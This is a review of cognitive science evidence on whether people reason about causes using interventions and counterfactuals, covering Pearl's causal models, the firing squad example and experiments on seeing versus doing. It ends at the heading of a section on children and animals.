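# Do people reason about causes with interventions and counterfactuals? The evidence from cognitive science

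## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

People reason about causes when they work out why a friend is upset, decide whether a defendant is guilty, or wonder which dish at dinner gave them a rash. According to one influential account, they do this by changing something in a mental model of how things work and seeing what follows. The entry on causal reasoning in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as an emerging view. On this view, a diner who suspects the seafood imagines the same evening without it and asks whether they would still have got the rash.

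In the mid-20th century, before the experiments, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people run internal models to predict the consequences of their actions. Later psychologists built theories of "mental models" mainly to explain logical deduction, and these theories handled causation poorly. Psychologists then took up a mathematical theory of causation from outside their field. Statisticians, economists and philosophers had contributed to it, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set it out in a book in 2000. Psychologists have used it both as a standard for checking people's answers and as a proposal about what people have in mind when they answer.

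### Variables, graphs and equations

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a marksman fires (yes or no) or how high a flame burns (off, low, medium or high). A causal graph joins variables with arrows. An arrow from X to Y shows that X is a direct cause of Y, meaning that changing X can change Y even when every other variable in the graph is held fixed. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes, since placing a new variable between X and Y makes X an indirect cause. Most of the theory concerns graphs without loops, in which no variable causes itself through other variables.

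Most of the experiments use graphs built from a few simple patterns. In a chain, X affects Y and Y affects Z. On a gas grill, for example, the gas level affects the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. In a common-cause graph, one variable affects two others. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and brings on a storm, but the barometer and the storm have no effect on each other. In a common-effect graph, two or more variables affect the same one, as when Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window and either rock can break it.

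A graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. A structural causal model adds the missing part. It is a set of variables in which an equation fixes each one from its direct causes and some unobserved background factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives these equations for the grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
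- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 to 3, and the other inputs are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the last equation gives 3, which means well done. The equals sign works in only one direction. The flame determines how the meat turns out, so swapping in a rarer steak would not turn down the flame, even though someone could use the last equation as ordinary algebra to calculate the flame from the state of the meat.

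An exogenous variable is a background factor, such as the position of the knob, whose causes the model does not represent. Once the exogenous variables have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables. Often nobody knows the exogenous values, so the modeller assigns them probabilities, and the equations then determine the probabilities for all the other variables.

The Markov condition links a graph to the statistics it should produce. Once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects carry further information about it. In symbols, P(X | direct causes of X, W) = P(X | direct causes of X), where W is any variable that is not downstream of X. A low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure. Likewise, a cook who can see the flame learns nothing more about the meat from the gas level.

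Common effects behave differently, because two independent causes become related once someone knows their effect. Suppose that Suzy and Billy each throw half the time, independently of each other, and that every throw breaks the window. Finding the window broken raises the probability that Suzy threw from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that Billy threw brings it back down to 1/2, because his rock already accounts for the damage. Lowering belief in one possible cause of an effect after learning that another was present is called explaining away.

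Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the Markov condition holds in any loop-free structural model whose background factors are independent of one another. The condition can fail if the modeller has left out a common cause or measured one too coarsely. For example, someone who knows only that the air pressure is "low" can still learn something from the exact barometer reading. In experiments, people's judgements often violate the condition, perhaps because they reason badly or because they are considering a cause the experimenter left out.

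The condition also shows why observation alone may not reveal the causal structure. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the common-cause graph X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. Observation cannot distinguish the three graphs without a further clue, such as which event came first, but an intervention on Y can. Changing Y affects only Z in the chain X → Y → Z, only X in the reversed chain, and both in the common-cause graph.

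### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl's theory separates three kinds of question: what follows from seeing that X has some value, what follows from making X have that value, and what would have followed if X had been different. The first kind concerns ordinary conditional probability. For example, P(storm | barometer low) is high because a low reading is evidence of low pressure.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). In the model, the reasoner replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations alone. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear. Someone who forces a barometer's needle down therefore learns nothing about the weather, so P(storm | do(barometer low)) equals P(storm). In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) similarly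 explained to psychologists that a person who has overridden the usual causes of an event should infer nothing about those causes from the event.

The philosopher James Woodward has built a theory of causation on the notion of an intervention. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (2007), he says that an intervention on X with respect to Y must change X in such a way that any change in Y can only come about through X. The definition does not mention human beings, so a natural event can qualify. A human action can also fail to qualify. For example, someone who lowered a barometer reading by lowering the air pressure would change the chance of a storm through the pressure, not the barometer, so this would be a bad test of whether barometers cause storms. A randomised drug trial meets the standard because a coin flip decides who gets the drug, instead of education,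 insurance and everything else that usually affects the choice.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different, given what did happen. Evaluating one involves the same surgery on the equations as an intervention, but the evidence comes from the actual world, where the change was not made. If a doctor treats a patient and sees that she does not recover, the probability that she recovered, given the treatment and that observation, is zero. But if she had no treatment and did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered with treatment may be quite high. In this second case, the observation belongs to the actual world and the treatment to an imagined one, so the reasoner has to apply what he learned in the actual world to the imagined one.

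Counterfactuals need more than a graph with probabilities on it. If half of all patients recover with a certain drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, with each patient's constitution determining whether they recover. Or it may cure half of them and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it. No trial that compares recovery rates could distinguish these two models. Yet a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway under the first model, and would have stayed ill without the drug under the second. Pearl (2013) points out in *Structural counterfactuals* that experimenters cannot measure the share of recovered patients who owe their recovery to treatment, because they cannot test the same patient both with and without it.

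### The firing squad

Pearl's best-known example brings the three questions together. In the version that Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, use, an officer (A) commands two marksmen (B and C). If he gives the order, both fire. The prisoner (D) dies if at least one of them does. With a background factor U for whatever makes the officer decide, the equations are:

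- A = U
- B = A
- C = A
- D = B or C

In the first case, seeing, someone who knows these rules but nothing else about what happened learns that marksman B did not fire. B always fires when ordered, so there was no order. Without an order, C did not fire either, so the prisoner is alive.

To illustrate doing, suppose a friend of the prisoner locks B in his quarters the night before. B will not fire, but this time his silence is not evidence about what the officer will decide. C still follows orders, so the prisoner will die if and only if the officer gives the order.

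In the counterfactual case, we know that the officer gave the order, both men fired and the prisoner died, and we ask whether the prisoner would have died if B had not fired. Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

1. Infer the background facts from the evidence (Pearl calls this abduction). The prisoner is dead, so somebody fired, so there was an order. U must have been such as to make the officer give it.
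2. Change the model (action). Delete the equation B = A, which cuts the link from the officer to B, and write B = 0 in its place.
3. Compute forward (prediction). U has the value it had in fact, so the order still stands. C obeys it and fires. The prisoner still dies.

| Situation | Order | B fires | C fires | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes | dies |
| Seeing that B did not fire, with no other news | no | no | no | lives |
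| Locking B away beforehand | not yet known | no | if ordered | dies if the order comes |
| Supposing B had not fired, given what happened | yes | no | yes | dies |

The same steps work when the marksmen are unreliable, as they are in artint.info's textbook treatment, *Counterfactual Reasoning*. A made-up example shows how much the prisoner's risk can differ across three cases in which B is observed, forced or imagined not to fire, so that only C can kill the prisoner. The order comes half the time, and each marksman independently fires with probability 0.9 if ordered to and 0.1 if not. If we see only that B did not fire, the probability that there was an order falls to 0.1, and the probability that C fired and the prisoner died is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If somebody locks B away, the probability of an order stays at 0.5, and the prisoner's risk is 0.5. If B in fact fired, the probability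 that there was an order rises to 0.9, and the probability that the prisoner would still have died had B not fired is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

In Pearl's notation, Y_x(u) is the value Y would have had if X had been x, in a situation with background facts u. He defines it as the solution for Y in the altered set of equations. When the reasoner is unsure of u, the abduction step replaces P(u) with P(u | evidence), and the answer is a probability.

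Some of these differences show up in ordinary English. Pearl borrows a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first sentence, the reasoner takes Kennedy's death as a known fact and adds the information that Oswald didn't kill him. In the second, the reasoner goes back to before the shooting, removes Oswald's shot and leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

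The philosopher David Lewis's older account defines counterfactuals by similarity between possible worlds. "If A had been so, B would have been so" is true, roughly, if B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. But it is hard to say what makes one world more like ours than another. Most people would agree that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and nothing happened, because someone had disconnected the switch, looks much more like the actual one. Pearl's rule avoids this result because the reasoner changes only what the supposition requires, and pressing the button requires no change to the wiring.

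People do not always follow this rule. They sometimes backtrack, reasoning from a counterfactual change back to its causes. For example, someone might say that if B had not fired, then the officer must not have given the order, and the prisoner would be alive.

### Causes in general and causes of one event

"Aspirin relieves headaches" is a general causal claim about kinds of event, while "The aspirin Jones took this morning relieved his headache" is about one event. The tools above apply most directly to general claims. On Woodward's account, X is a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. A marksman's shot easily meets this condition, because intervening on it would change the outcome whenever the other man doesn't fire.

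Claims about what caused a single event are harder to judge. The obvious test, whether the effect would have happened without the supposed cause, does not identify every cause. We have just worked out that the prisoner would have died without B's shot, and by the same reasoning he would have died without C's. By this test neither man killed him, although both plainly did. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to bring about the effect. The test also fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Billy will throw at a window only if Suzy does not. She throws and breaks it. Billy would have broken it if she had not thrown, so the test does not count her throw as a cause.

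One repair, based on work by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, lets the reasoner hold some facts at their actual values and change several things at once. Billy did not throw, and if the reasoner holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the window survives, so her throw was a cause. In the marksmen case, removing both shots saves the prisoner but removing either one alone does not, so each shot counts as part of the smallest change that would have saved him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no definition so far matches intuition in every case.

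All of these are dependence theories, in which a cause makes a difference to whether its effect happens. Some theorists define this difference in terms of probability (the cause makes the effect more likely), others in terms of counterfactuals or, like Woodward, interventions. Dependence theories explain well why people should care about the distinction between causes and mere correlations, because people who know what makes a difference to an outcome know how to change it. Overdetermination and backup causes remain a problem for these theories in both philosophy and psychology.

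Process theories hold that a cause is linked to its effect by an unbroken physical process, such as the transfer of force when two billiard balls collide. Philosophers who take this view often deny that causation has anything to do with what would have happened in some other situation. They can account for two bullets that both reach the prisoner, but they have difficulty with causes that work by removing an obstacle. For example, lactose makes the bacterium *E. coli* produce a lactose-digesting enzyme by disabling an agent that otherwise blocks production. Woodward observes that no energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme, though whether the enzyme appears depends on whether lactose is there, and biologists treat the relation as causal. If ordinary people agree with the biologists, that is a problem for process theories as accounts of how people think.

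### Three claims about the mind

The account so far comes from logic and philosophy. Pearl wrote in 2013 that the theory's success in the empirical sciences does not prove its merits as a theory of human reasoning, and that the evidence for it as such a theory was mixed. That evidence is easier to weigh if we separate three claims that are easily confused.

The weakest claim is that people represent causal structure. They know, or assume, which things affect which and in what direction, and they use this knowledge to predict and explain. The rival theory is associative and holds that people only track how strongly things go together, for instance through the difference between P(effect | cause) and P(effect | no cause). By that measure, a barometer reading would count as a strong cause of storms, even though it doesn't cause them. It would count against the structure claim if people who saw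 identical figures but heard different stories about what affects what gave the same answers about what an intervention would do. Violations of the Markov condition are less damaging. They suggest that people's model differs somewhat from the experimenter's, but it could still represent which things affect which.

A bolder claim is that people treat suppositions as interventions. If so, people asked to suppose that B had not fired will ignore the link between the officer and B, and still assume that the order was given. Sloman and Lagnado contrast this with a reading in plain if-then logic, in which "if p then q" and "not q" together imply "not p". A person who took the rules of the firing squad as mere conditionals could therefore conclude that there was no order. Such backtracking answers would count against the intervention claim but not against the structure claim, since a person needs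 to know what causes what in order to backtrack. How strongly they count depends on the wording of the question. "If B had not fired" leaves open why he did not, and a missing order is one possible reason, so a backtracking answer to that question is weak evidence against the intervention claim. It would be much stronger evidence if the question had stated that somebody stepped in and stopped him.

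Another claim is that people judge causes by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Woodward (2008), in *Psychological Studies of Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning*, asks whether causal reasoning involves such comparisons. Hoerl, McCormack and Beck, in *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, discuss the strong form of the claim, in which counterfactual thought is an essential part of the processing behind causal judgements, at least in the central cases. The other two claims could be true of a person without this one, since he might answer every question about the firing squad as Pearl would and still decide who killed the prisoner by checking whose bullets hit him. The comparison claim would be weakened if people could judge causes competently before they could handle the matching counterfactuals, or if their judgements followed contact and force when the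 difference a cause makes stayed the same. Overdetermination is a less decisive test. When people blame both marksmen, their judgements refute the simple version of the claim, in which they ask only whether the prisoner would have lived without this one shot, but not a version with Halpern's refinements.

The comparison claim is harder to refute if "counterfactual" is defined broadly. Some psychologists use the word narrowly, for holding in mind both what happened and what might have happened instead. Woodward uses it broadly enough to include "If I drop this pencil, it will fall to the floor", which is reasonable for someone interested in planning. A child who fails at the narrow kind of reasoning may still manage the broad kind, so a finding that refutes the narrow version of the claim may not refute the broad one.

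Explaining causal reasoning through counterfactuals may also be circular, because counterfactuals themselves depend on causal facts. Suppose a coin has landed heads and somebody says, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." That is true if the bet could not have affected the coin, but doubtful if a swindler tossed it. People can therefore hardly have got all their causal knowledge from counterfactuals. Hoerl and colleagues note that this objection applies to theories that try to reduce causal claims to counterfactual ones. It is less of a problem for the hypothesis about mental models, in which a person already has general causal knowledge and uses it to work out what would have happened on one occasion.

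Each of the claims can also be about the answers people give or about the steps they take to reach them, and these need different tests. Pearl's three steps are one way to solve the firing squad problem. Another textbook method builds a single enlarged network containing both the actual and the imagined events, with shared background factors, and then computes an ordinary conditional probability. The two methods give identical answers, so answers alone cannot show which one a person used. A person might also use neither, and instead try out a few concrete possibilities or remember a similar case. Evidence about the steps has to come from where people look while they are judging, how long they take, and the mistakes they make when a problem gets too big for them.

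## Experiments on learning causes by watching and by acting

In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer tested whether people represent causal structure. They gave students at the University of Göttingen the same data with different stories about which variables affect which. The students studied records of a system without acting on it, then predicted what they would find if they saw that a variable had a certain value, and what they would find if somebody set it to that value.

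### Predicting the effects of actions nobody has tried

In the second and simplest of their four experiments, 48 students read about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees, called sonin, pixin and xanthan. Half read that pixin was thought to cause the other two (sonin ← pixin → xanthan). The other half read about a chain in which sonin causes pixin and pixin causes xanthan. Everyone then received the same list of 20 chimpanzees. Eight had raised levels of all three substances, eight had normal levels of all three, and four had mixed levels.

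The students next imagined 20 new chimpanzees. In the "seeing" questions, a doctor had examined the animals and found that all had raised sonin or all had normal sonin. In the "doing" questions, the doctor had injected them with something that raised or lowered their sonin. The students estimated how many of the 20 would have raised xanthan.

The seeing questions have the same answers under both stories. On the list, half the animals had raised pixin, and each of the other substances matched pixin in 90% of cases. An animal with raised sonin therefore has raised pixin with probability 0.9. The probability that its xanthan is also raised is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20.

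The doing questions have different answers in the two stories. In the chain, nothing in the model causes sonin, so injecting it cuts no arrow and the answer is still 16. In the common-cause story, the injection cuts the arrow from pixin to sonin. Sonin then gives no information about pixin, which is still raised in half the animals. The chance of raised xanthan is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, or 10 of the 20 animals.

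Students who had read about the chain gave mean answers of 13.7 for animals seen to have raised sonin and 14.0 for animals injected with it. Students who had read the common-cause story gave 14.8 and 9.0. Both groups saw the same figures, so the difference must come from the story. The chain group's answers also rule out the explanation that people give lower numbers whenever a question mentions an injection.

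The first experiment used five substances connected by causal links that never failed. Ten of the chimpanzees on the list had raised levels of all five, and ten had normal levels. In one story, pixin raised histamine and also, by a separate route, sonin. Raising histamine would then not affect sonin, so 10 of 20 new animals whose histamine was raised by intervention should have had raised sonin. The students' mean estimate was 8.5, compared with 17.4 for animals merely observed to have raised histamine. They could not have copied the lower estimate from the list, because every animal on it with raised histamine also had raised sonin. In the other story, one causal link was reversed so that histamine could affect sonin, and the two means were almost equal, at 17.7 and 17.4.

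People might also answer 10 out of 20 when they have no idea, so Waldmann and Hagmayer changed the numbers but kept the causal structure in their third and fourth experiments, each with 32 students. A bacterium in dogs caused both stomach trouble and antibodies, and the students estimated how many of 20 new dogs would have antibodies. In the third experiment, the bacterium had infected either 16 or 4 of the 20 dogs on the list. In the fourth, it was a strong cause of one effect and a weak cause of the other.

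The table gives the mean answers out of 20, with the correct answers in brackets.

| Story and data | Seen present or raised | Seen absent or normal | Produced or raised by someone | Removed or lowered by someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: histamine has no route to sonin | 17.4 (20) | 3.0 (0) | 8.5 (10) | 4.8 (10) |
| 1: histamine has a route to sonin | 17.4 (20) | 2.3 (0) | 17.7 (20) | 3.6 (10) |
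| 2: common cause | 14.8 (16) | 3.3 (4) | 9.0 (10) | 6.3 (10) |
| 2: chain | 13.7 (16) | 3.1 (4) | 14.0 (16) | 3.1 (4) |
| 3: infection common | 18.2 (19) | 2.1 (4) | 13.3 (15) | 9.0 (15) |
| 3: infection rare | 13.5 (16) | 2.4 (1) | 8.3 (5) | 5.9 (5) |
| 4: weak link to antibodies | 7.8 (9) | 1.3 (1) | 7.3 (5) | 5.9 (5) |
| 4: strong link to antibodies | 15.3 (18) | 5.9 (7) | 8.6 (10) | 8.6 (10) |

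The students took into account how common infection was, but not enough. If someone gives stomach trouble to 20 dogs, the estimated number with antibodies should rise from 5 when infection is rare to 15 when it is common, but the students' estimates rose only from 8.3 to 13.3. There is weaker evidence that they used the strength of the links when predicting the effects of actions. Their predictions for strong and weak links differed significantly only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

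Students did worst when the imagined action removed something. Curing a dog's stomach trouble should not change its antibodies, yet where infection was common the estimate fell from 13.3 to 9.0. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some students answered as if the question had been about observing rather than acting. In the chimpanzee story, some students said that lowering histamine below its normal level might also lower sonin below normal. The answers also varied widely. In the common-cause story, the standard deviation for the injection question was almost 6 on a scale of 20, so a mean near 10 does not show that most students said 10.

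All of these questions are about new animals, so they test interventional reasoning, not counterfactual reasoning. A counterfactual question would pick one of the ten chimpanzees with raised levels of everything and ask whether its sonin would still have been raised if someone had kept its histamine down. In the story where histamine has no route to sonin, the answer is yes for all ten, because the record shows that each had raised pixin. For new animals, about which nothing is known, the answer is yes for only half. None of the other studies in this section tests counterfactual reasoning either.

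### Learning one case at a time

The Göttingen students had the whole list in front of them and could take notes, which made the task closer to solving a puzzle than to learning from experience, where cases come one by one. *Doing After Seeing* (Meder, Hagmayer and Waldmann, 2005) removed both aids and showed 24 students 40 wine casks one at a time on a screen. Substance A could produce B and C, and B and C could each produce D. The students knew these links but had to learn their strengths from the casks. Afterwards they imagined 40 new casks in which somebody had found C, found no C, added C or blocked C, and estimated how many would contain A and how many D.

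Finding C is evidence of A, because A produces C, but adding C is not. The correct estimate for A is 38 casks if C is found and 4 if it is missing, but 20 whether somebody adds C or blocks it. The students' mean estimates were 30.5 when C was found and 17.1 when it was missing, compared with 25.5 when it was added and 27.3 when it was blocked. All four means were some way off, but the students correctly gave a higher estimate when C was found than when it was missing, and similar estimates whether it was added or blocked.

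The questions about D are harder because C bears on D in two ways. It produces D directly, and it is also a sign of A, which produces D through B. Pearl calls this second connection a backdoor, and intervening on C closes it. The correct answers for seeing and doing therefore differ mainly when C is absent. If someone observes no C, there is probably no A and hence no B, and only 5 casks in 40 should contain D. If someone blocks C, half the casks still contain A, which can produce D through B, and 14 should contain D. The students estimated 14.8 and 21.6. When C was present, the correct answers for seeing and doing were close together (36 and 33), and so were the students' estimates (29.7 and 27.5).

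Another 24 students saw the same casks with the order of events reversed, so that D came first, then B and C, then A. They had to keep to the causal order they had read about despite what they saw on the screen. They managed this for A, where their estimates still changed with what they observed but not with interventions. In their estimates for D, they no longer distinguished finding no C (18.3) from blocking it (20.3). Meder and colleagues argue that estimating A after an intervention requires knowing only how often A occurs, while estimating D requires knowing how strongly B and C produce it. Students who always see D first have to work this out backwards.

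### What associations can and cannot explain

Defenders of the associative account can reply that learners need no graph, because a good rule for learning associations already filters out many false causes. The best-known rule is due to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one occasion. λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and is zero if the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The term in brackets measures surprise. Suppose a sailor who can already predict storms perfectly from the air pressure starts to watch a barometer too. The storms do not surprise him, so the barometer gains no strength. Under this rule, what a cue gains depends on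 how well the other cues present already predict the outcome, which a bare correlation ignores.

The account becomes stronger still if people store what they learn by watching separately from what they learn by acting. Psychologists have long distinguished classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, from instrumental conditioning, in which it learns what its own actions bring. A person could learn by watching that low readings come before storms, and learn by trying it that pushing the needle down brings no storm. For most everyday actions, which people have tried many times, these two kinds of learning give the same answers as a causal model.

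An account with separate stores for watching and acting fails for actions that nobody has tried. The students in Göttingen never injected a chimpanzee, so their store for actions would have been empty. A defender could assume that untried actions inherit their strengths from watching. This would fit the answers of the students who read about a chain, but it predicts that the common-cause students would answer about 15 for the injection, and they answered 9. A general discount for untried actions would fit the common-cause answers but no longer fit the chain answers. No adjustment of this kind can work, because the two groups had identical data.

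Even the surprise rule has trouble with causal chains. If A causes B and B causes E, then B alone predicts E as well as A and B together do. The rule ends up attributing E to B rather than A, although changing A can also change E.

Some defenders propose that people reason about summaries, such as a list of chimpanzees, but fall back on associations when cases come one by one. The results with the wine casks count against this, because even the students who saw events in reverse order, and had the most reason to fall back on something simple, distinguished seeing from doing when they estimated A. But these students had read about the graph beforehand, so the results don't rule out that they learned the strengths of the links by association and applied the graph afterwards. Waldmann and Hagmayer themselves hold that people usually get the causal structure from instructions, the order of events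 or past experience, and use data mainly to fill in the numbers.

### Treating one's own choice as an intervention

The same distinction matters when people decide what to do. Suppose people who own running shoes are healthier than people who do not, but only because health-conscious people tend to buy them. A shopper who treats her choice as an intervention will ignore the correlation and consider only what buying the shoes would cause.

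In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman ran four experiments to test whether people think of their choices this way. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind the scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices much as they treated interventions. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss exceptions, such as self-deception. For example, someone who buys shoes to feel like a healthy person is trying to become healthy by producing a sign of health.

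People who reason well about a small causal structure may still choose poorly in a larger one. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, asked participants to rate and choose among ways of dealing with hoof problems in horses, a subject unfamiliar to most people. Most of the options helped, but they acted at different points in the causal chain. Some removed the conditions that let the problem develop, while others removed only its visible signs, so it would soon return. Participants saw causal diagrams with varying amounts of detail about the mechanisms. Detailed diagrams made them slightly less sceptical of acting early in the chain, but they still preferred the options that fixed the symptoms.

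This preference need not be a mistake in causal reasoning. If each link in a chain works 80% of the time, an action three links away from the problem reaches it only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). But Müller notes in reviewing earlier work that people also tend to assume effects fade along a chain when they do not. Several of the studies in that review found that people instead preferred to act on root causes, especially when they had long-term goals. Other studies found that causal diagrams often failed to improve people's choices, partly because people also considered side effects, feasibility and their own beliefs, which the diagrams left out.

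### Finding the structure by watching and by acting

In the learning experiments so far, participants were told what affected what. Working this out for oneself is harder. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) gave learners data from chains, common-cause systems and common-effect systems, where the order of events gave no clue to the structure. Learners who only watched learned something about the structure. Those who could intervene did somewhat better, but still far from perfectly.

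In *Learning Causal Structure*, Lagnado and Sloman (2002) looked more closely at the errors people make when they learn by watching. They asked 33 students at Brown University to play engineers testing a rocket, or chemists making a perfume. In the rocket story, temperature affected pressure and pressure affected whether the rocket launched. Temperature was high half the time, and each link worked with probability 0.8. Nothing else could raise the pressure or launch the rocket. Each student did one task by watching 50 tests and the other by running 50 tests, setting either the temperature or the pressure each time. The students then chose among five possible graphs.

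The watchers saw these results:

| Temperature | Pressure | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 16 | 4 |
| high | low | 0 | 5 |
| low | high | 0 | 0 |
| low | low | 0 | 25 |

Most watchers chose a common-effect graph, in which temperature and pressure are separate causes of the launch. This choice is understandable because the rocket never launched unless both were high. The row of zeros is evidence against it. If temperature and pressure were independent, about 10 of the 50 tests should have combined a low temperature with a high pressure, and none did. To notice this, a watcher has to compare the two supposed causes with each other, but the task draws attention to the launch. The associative account also predicts the watchers' error, since it treats temperature and pressure as two cues competing to predict one outcome.

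When the students could act, they chose the correct chain more often than any other graph, but their choices as a group did not differ reliably from guessing. Their estimates improved more clearly. In a chain, an engineer who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the launch from the temperature, so her estimate should be the same with or without it. After acting, 19 of the 33 students gave equal estimates with and without the temperature, compared with 8 after watching.

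The students who had acted also estimated the chance of high pressure given low temperature. It should be zero, because pressure is never high by itself when temperature is low. But a student who sets the pressure to high will find the temperature low about half the time, because her action has broken the link between the two. The students' estimates were close to the raw frequencies they had seen, as though they had included the tests in which they had raised the pressure themselves. This could mean that they failed to treat their own actions as interventions. Lagnado and Sloman also allow that the students may have taken the question to be about how often the two values had appeared together, or that most of them may have had the wrong graph in mind.

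Acting might help learners because it gives them different data, lets them choose the data, and puts their own action before its effects in time. Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, tried to separate these explanations in four experiments on causal chains. People who intervened again chose the right model more often than those who only observed. Two of the experiments ruled out the explanation that the two groups had received different information. The last of the four supported the timing explanation, in which people who act and then see something change assume that their action caused the change.

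The advantage of acting therefore does not prove that people cut arrows in a mental graph. The timing cue works without any graph, and people could also learn from it through instrumental conditioning. It is a good cue in ordinary life, because effects do not come before their causes, but it can mislead when something else happens to change just after the action. Timing may not fully explain the advantage, though, because learners also do worse when they carry out tests that somebody else has chosen, and the loss is smaller when they can follow how that person chose them.

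People can also learn causal structure just by watching when conditions are easier. Suppose an engineer sees that stations A and B lose power together in some blackouts and B loses power alone in others, but A never does. She can reasonably conclude that A supplies B. People learn well from such observations when causes always produce their effects, or when each pattern they see has a single starting point. The rocket task was harder for watchers because the rocket failed to launch in a fifth of the high-pressure tests.

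### Choosing what to test

An intervention teaches something only if the hypotheses disagree about what it will do. The standard measure of its value is expected information gain, the amount by which a learner can expect a test to reduce her uncertainty. Uncertainty about which graph g is correct is measured in bits:

H = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g)

With two equally likely graphs, H is 1 bit, and when the learner is certain it is 0. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it, minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

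EIG(test) = H(before) − Σ P(outcome | test) × H(after that outcome)

A learner might be given a box with three lights, A, B and C, which are all off and come on only if someone or another light switches them on. She thinks the box is equally likely to be wired as a chain (A → B → C) or as a common cause (B ← A → C). The simplest case is one where the wiring never fails. If she switches on A, all three lights come on under either hypothesis, so she learns nothing. If she switches on B, C comes on in the chain but stays off in the common-cause system, so this one test identifies the wiring and gives her 1 bit of information.

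Now suppose that each link works only 80% of the time. When she switches on B, C comes on with probability 0.8 if the box is a chain and never if it is not, so the overall probability that C comes on is 0.4. If C comes on, she knows that the box is a chain. If C stays off, which has probability 0.6, the chance that it is a chain falls to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is 1 − (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65) = 0.61 bits.

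| Test | If a chain | If a common cause | Gain with perfect links | Gain with 80% links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on A | B and C can come on | B and C can come on | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Switch on B | C can come on | nothing else comes on | 1 bit | 0.61 bits |
| Switch on C | nothing else comes on | nothing else comes on | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Switching on A is now slightly useful, because C might come on without B, which can happen only in the common-cause system. But it is only a fifth as useful as switching on B.

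Many people would still switch on A. Steyvers and colleagues had already noticed that learners like to intervene at the source of a system. In *Modeling active learning decisions during causal learning*, Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis asked people to decide between two causal hypotheses. People often chose useful tests, but they also frequently chose tests whose expected results were typical of one hypothesis and could not always separate it from the other. In this positive test strategy, the learner takes one hypothesis and does whatever should produce a striking result if it is true. Switching on A should light up the whole box whether the box is a chain or a common-cause system, but a learner who has only the chain in mind will not notice that both predict the same result.

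Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis later compared how well information gain and positive testing describe individual people's choices in *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2015). A mixture of the two strategies described them better than either one alone. People chose tests that separated the hypotheses more often after finding that positive testing was hurting their performance, and less often under time pressure. We would expect this if positive testing takes less mental effort, since it requires thinking about one graph at a time, whereas information gain requires comparing the results of every test under every graph.

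Comparing every possible graph soon becomes unmanageable. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281, and no one keeps a probability for each of these in mind. A more plausible proposal is that learners hold one graph at a time and revise it locally, adding, removing or reversing an arrow when this seems necessary to fit new evidence. Its proponents borrow an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship plank by plank on the open sea. The proposal also holds that learners choose tests to settle one uncertain part of the graph rather than the whole graph.

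Learners' answers partly support this. They seem to forget much of the evidence from earlier tests, but they stay close to the graph they have already drawn, which preserves some of what they have forgotten. In one task, 79 people ran 12 tests on each of five three-variable systems and updated their drawing after every test. On average they got 9 of the 15 possible connections right, compared with 5 expected from guessing, and they drew 34% of the graphs without error, compared with under 4% expected from guessing. Their tests were almost three times as informative as random ones and half as informative as the best available.

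Participants' most common mistake was to add a direct arrow from A to C when the system was a chain from A through B to C. People make this mistake if they draw an arrow from whatever they switched on to everything that came on afterwards. To avoid it, they have to switch on A while holding B off and see whether C still comes on.

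## Evidence from children and animals

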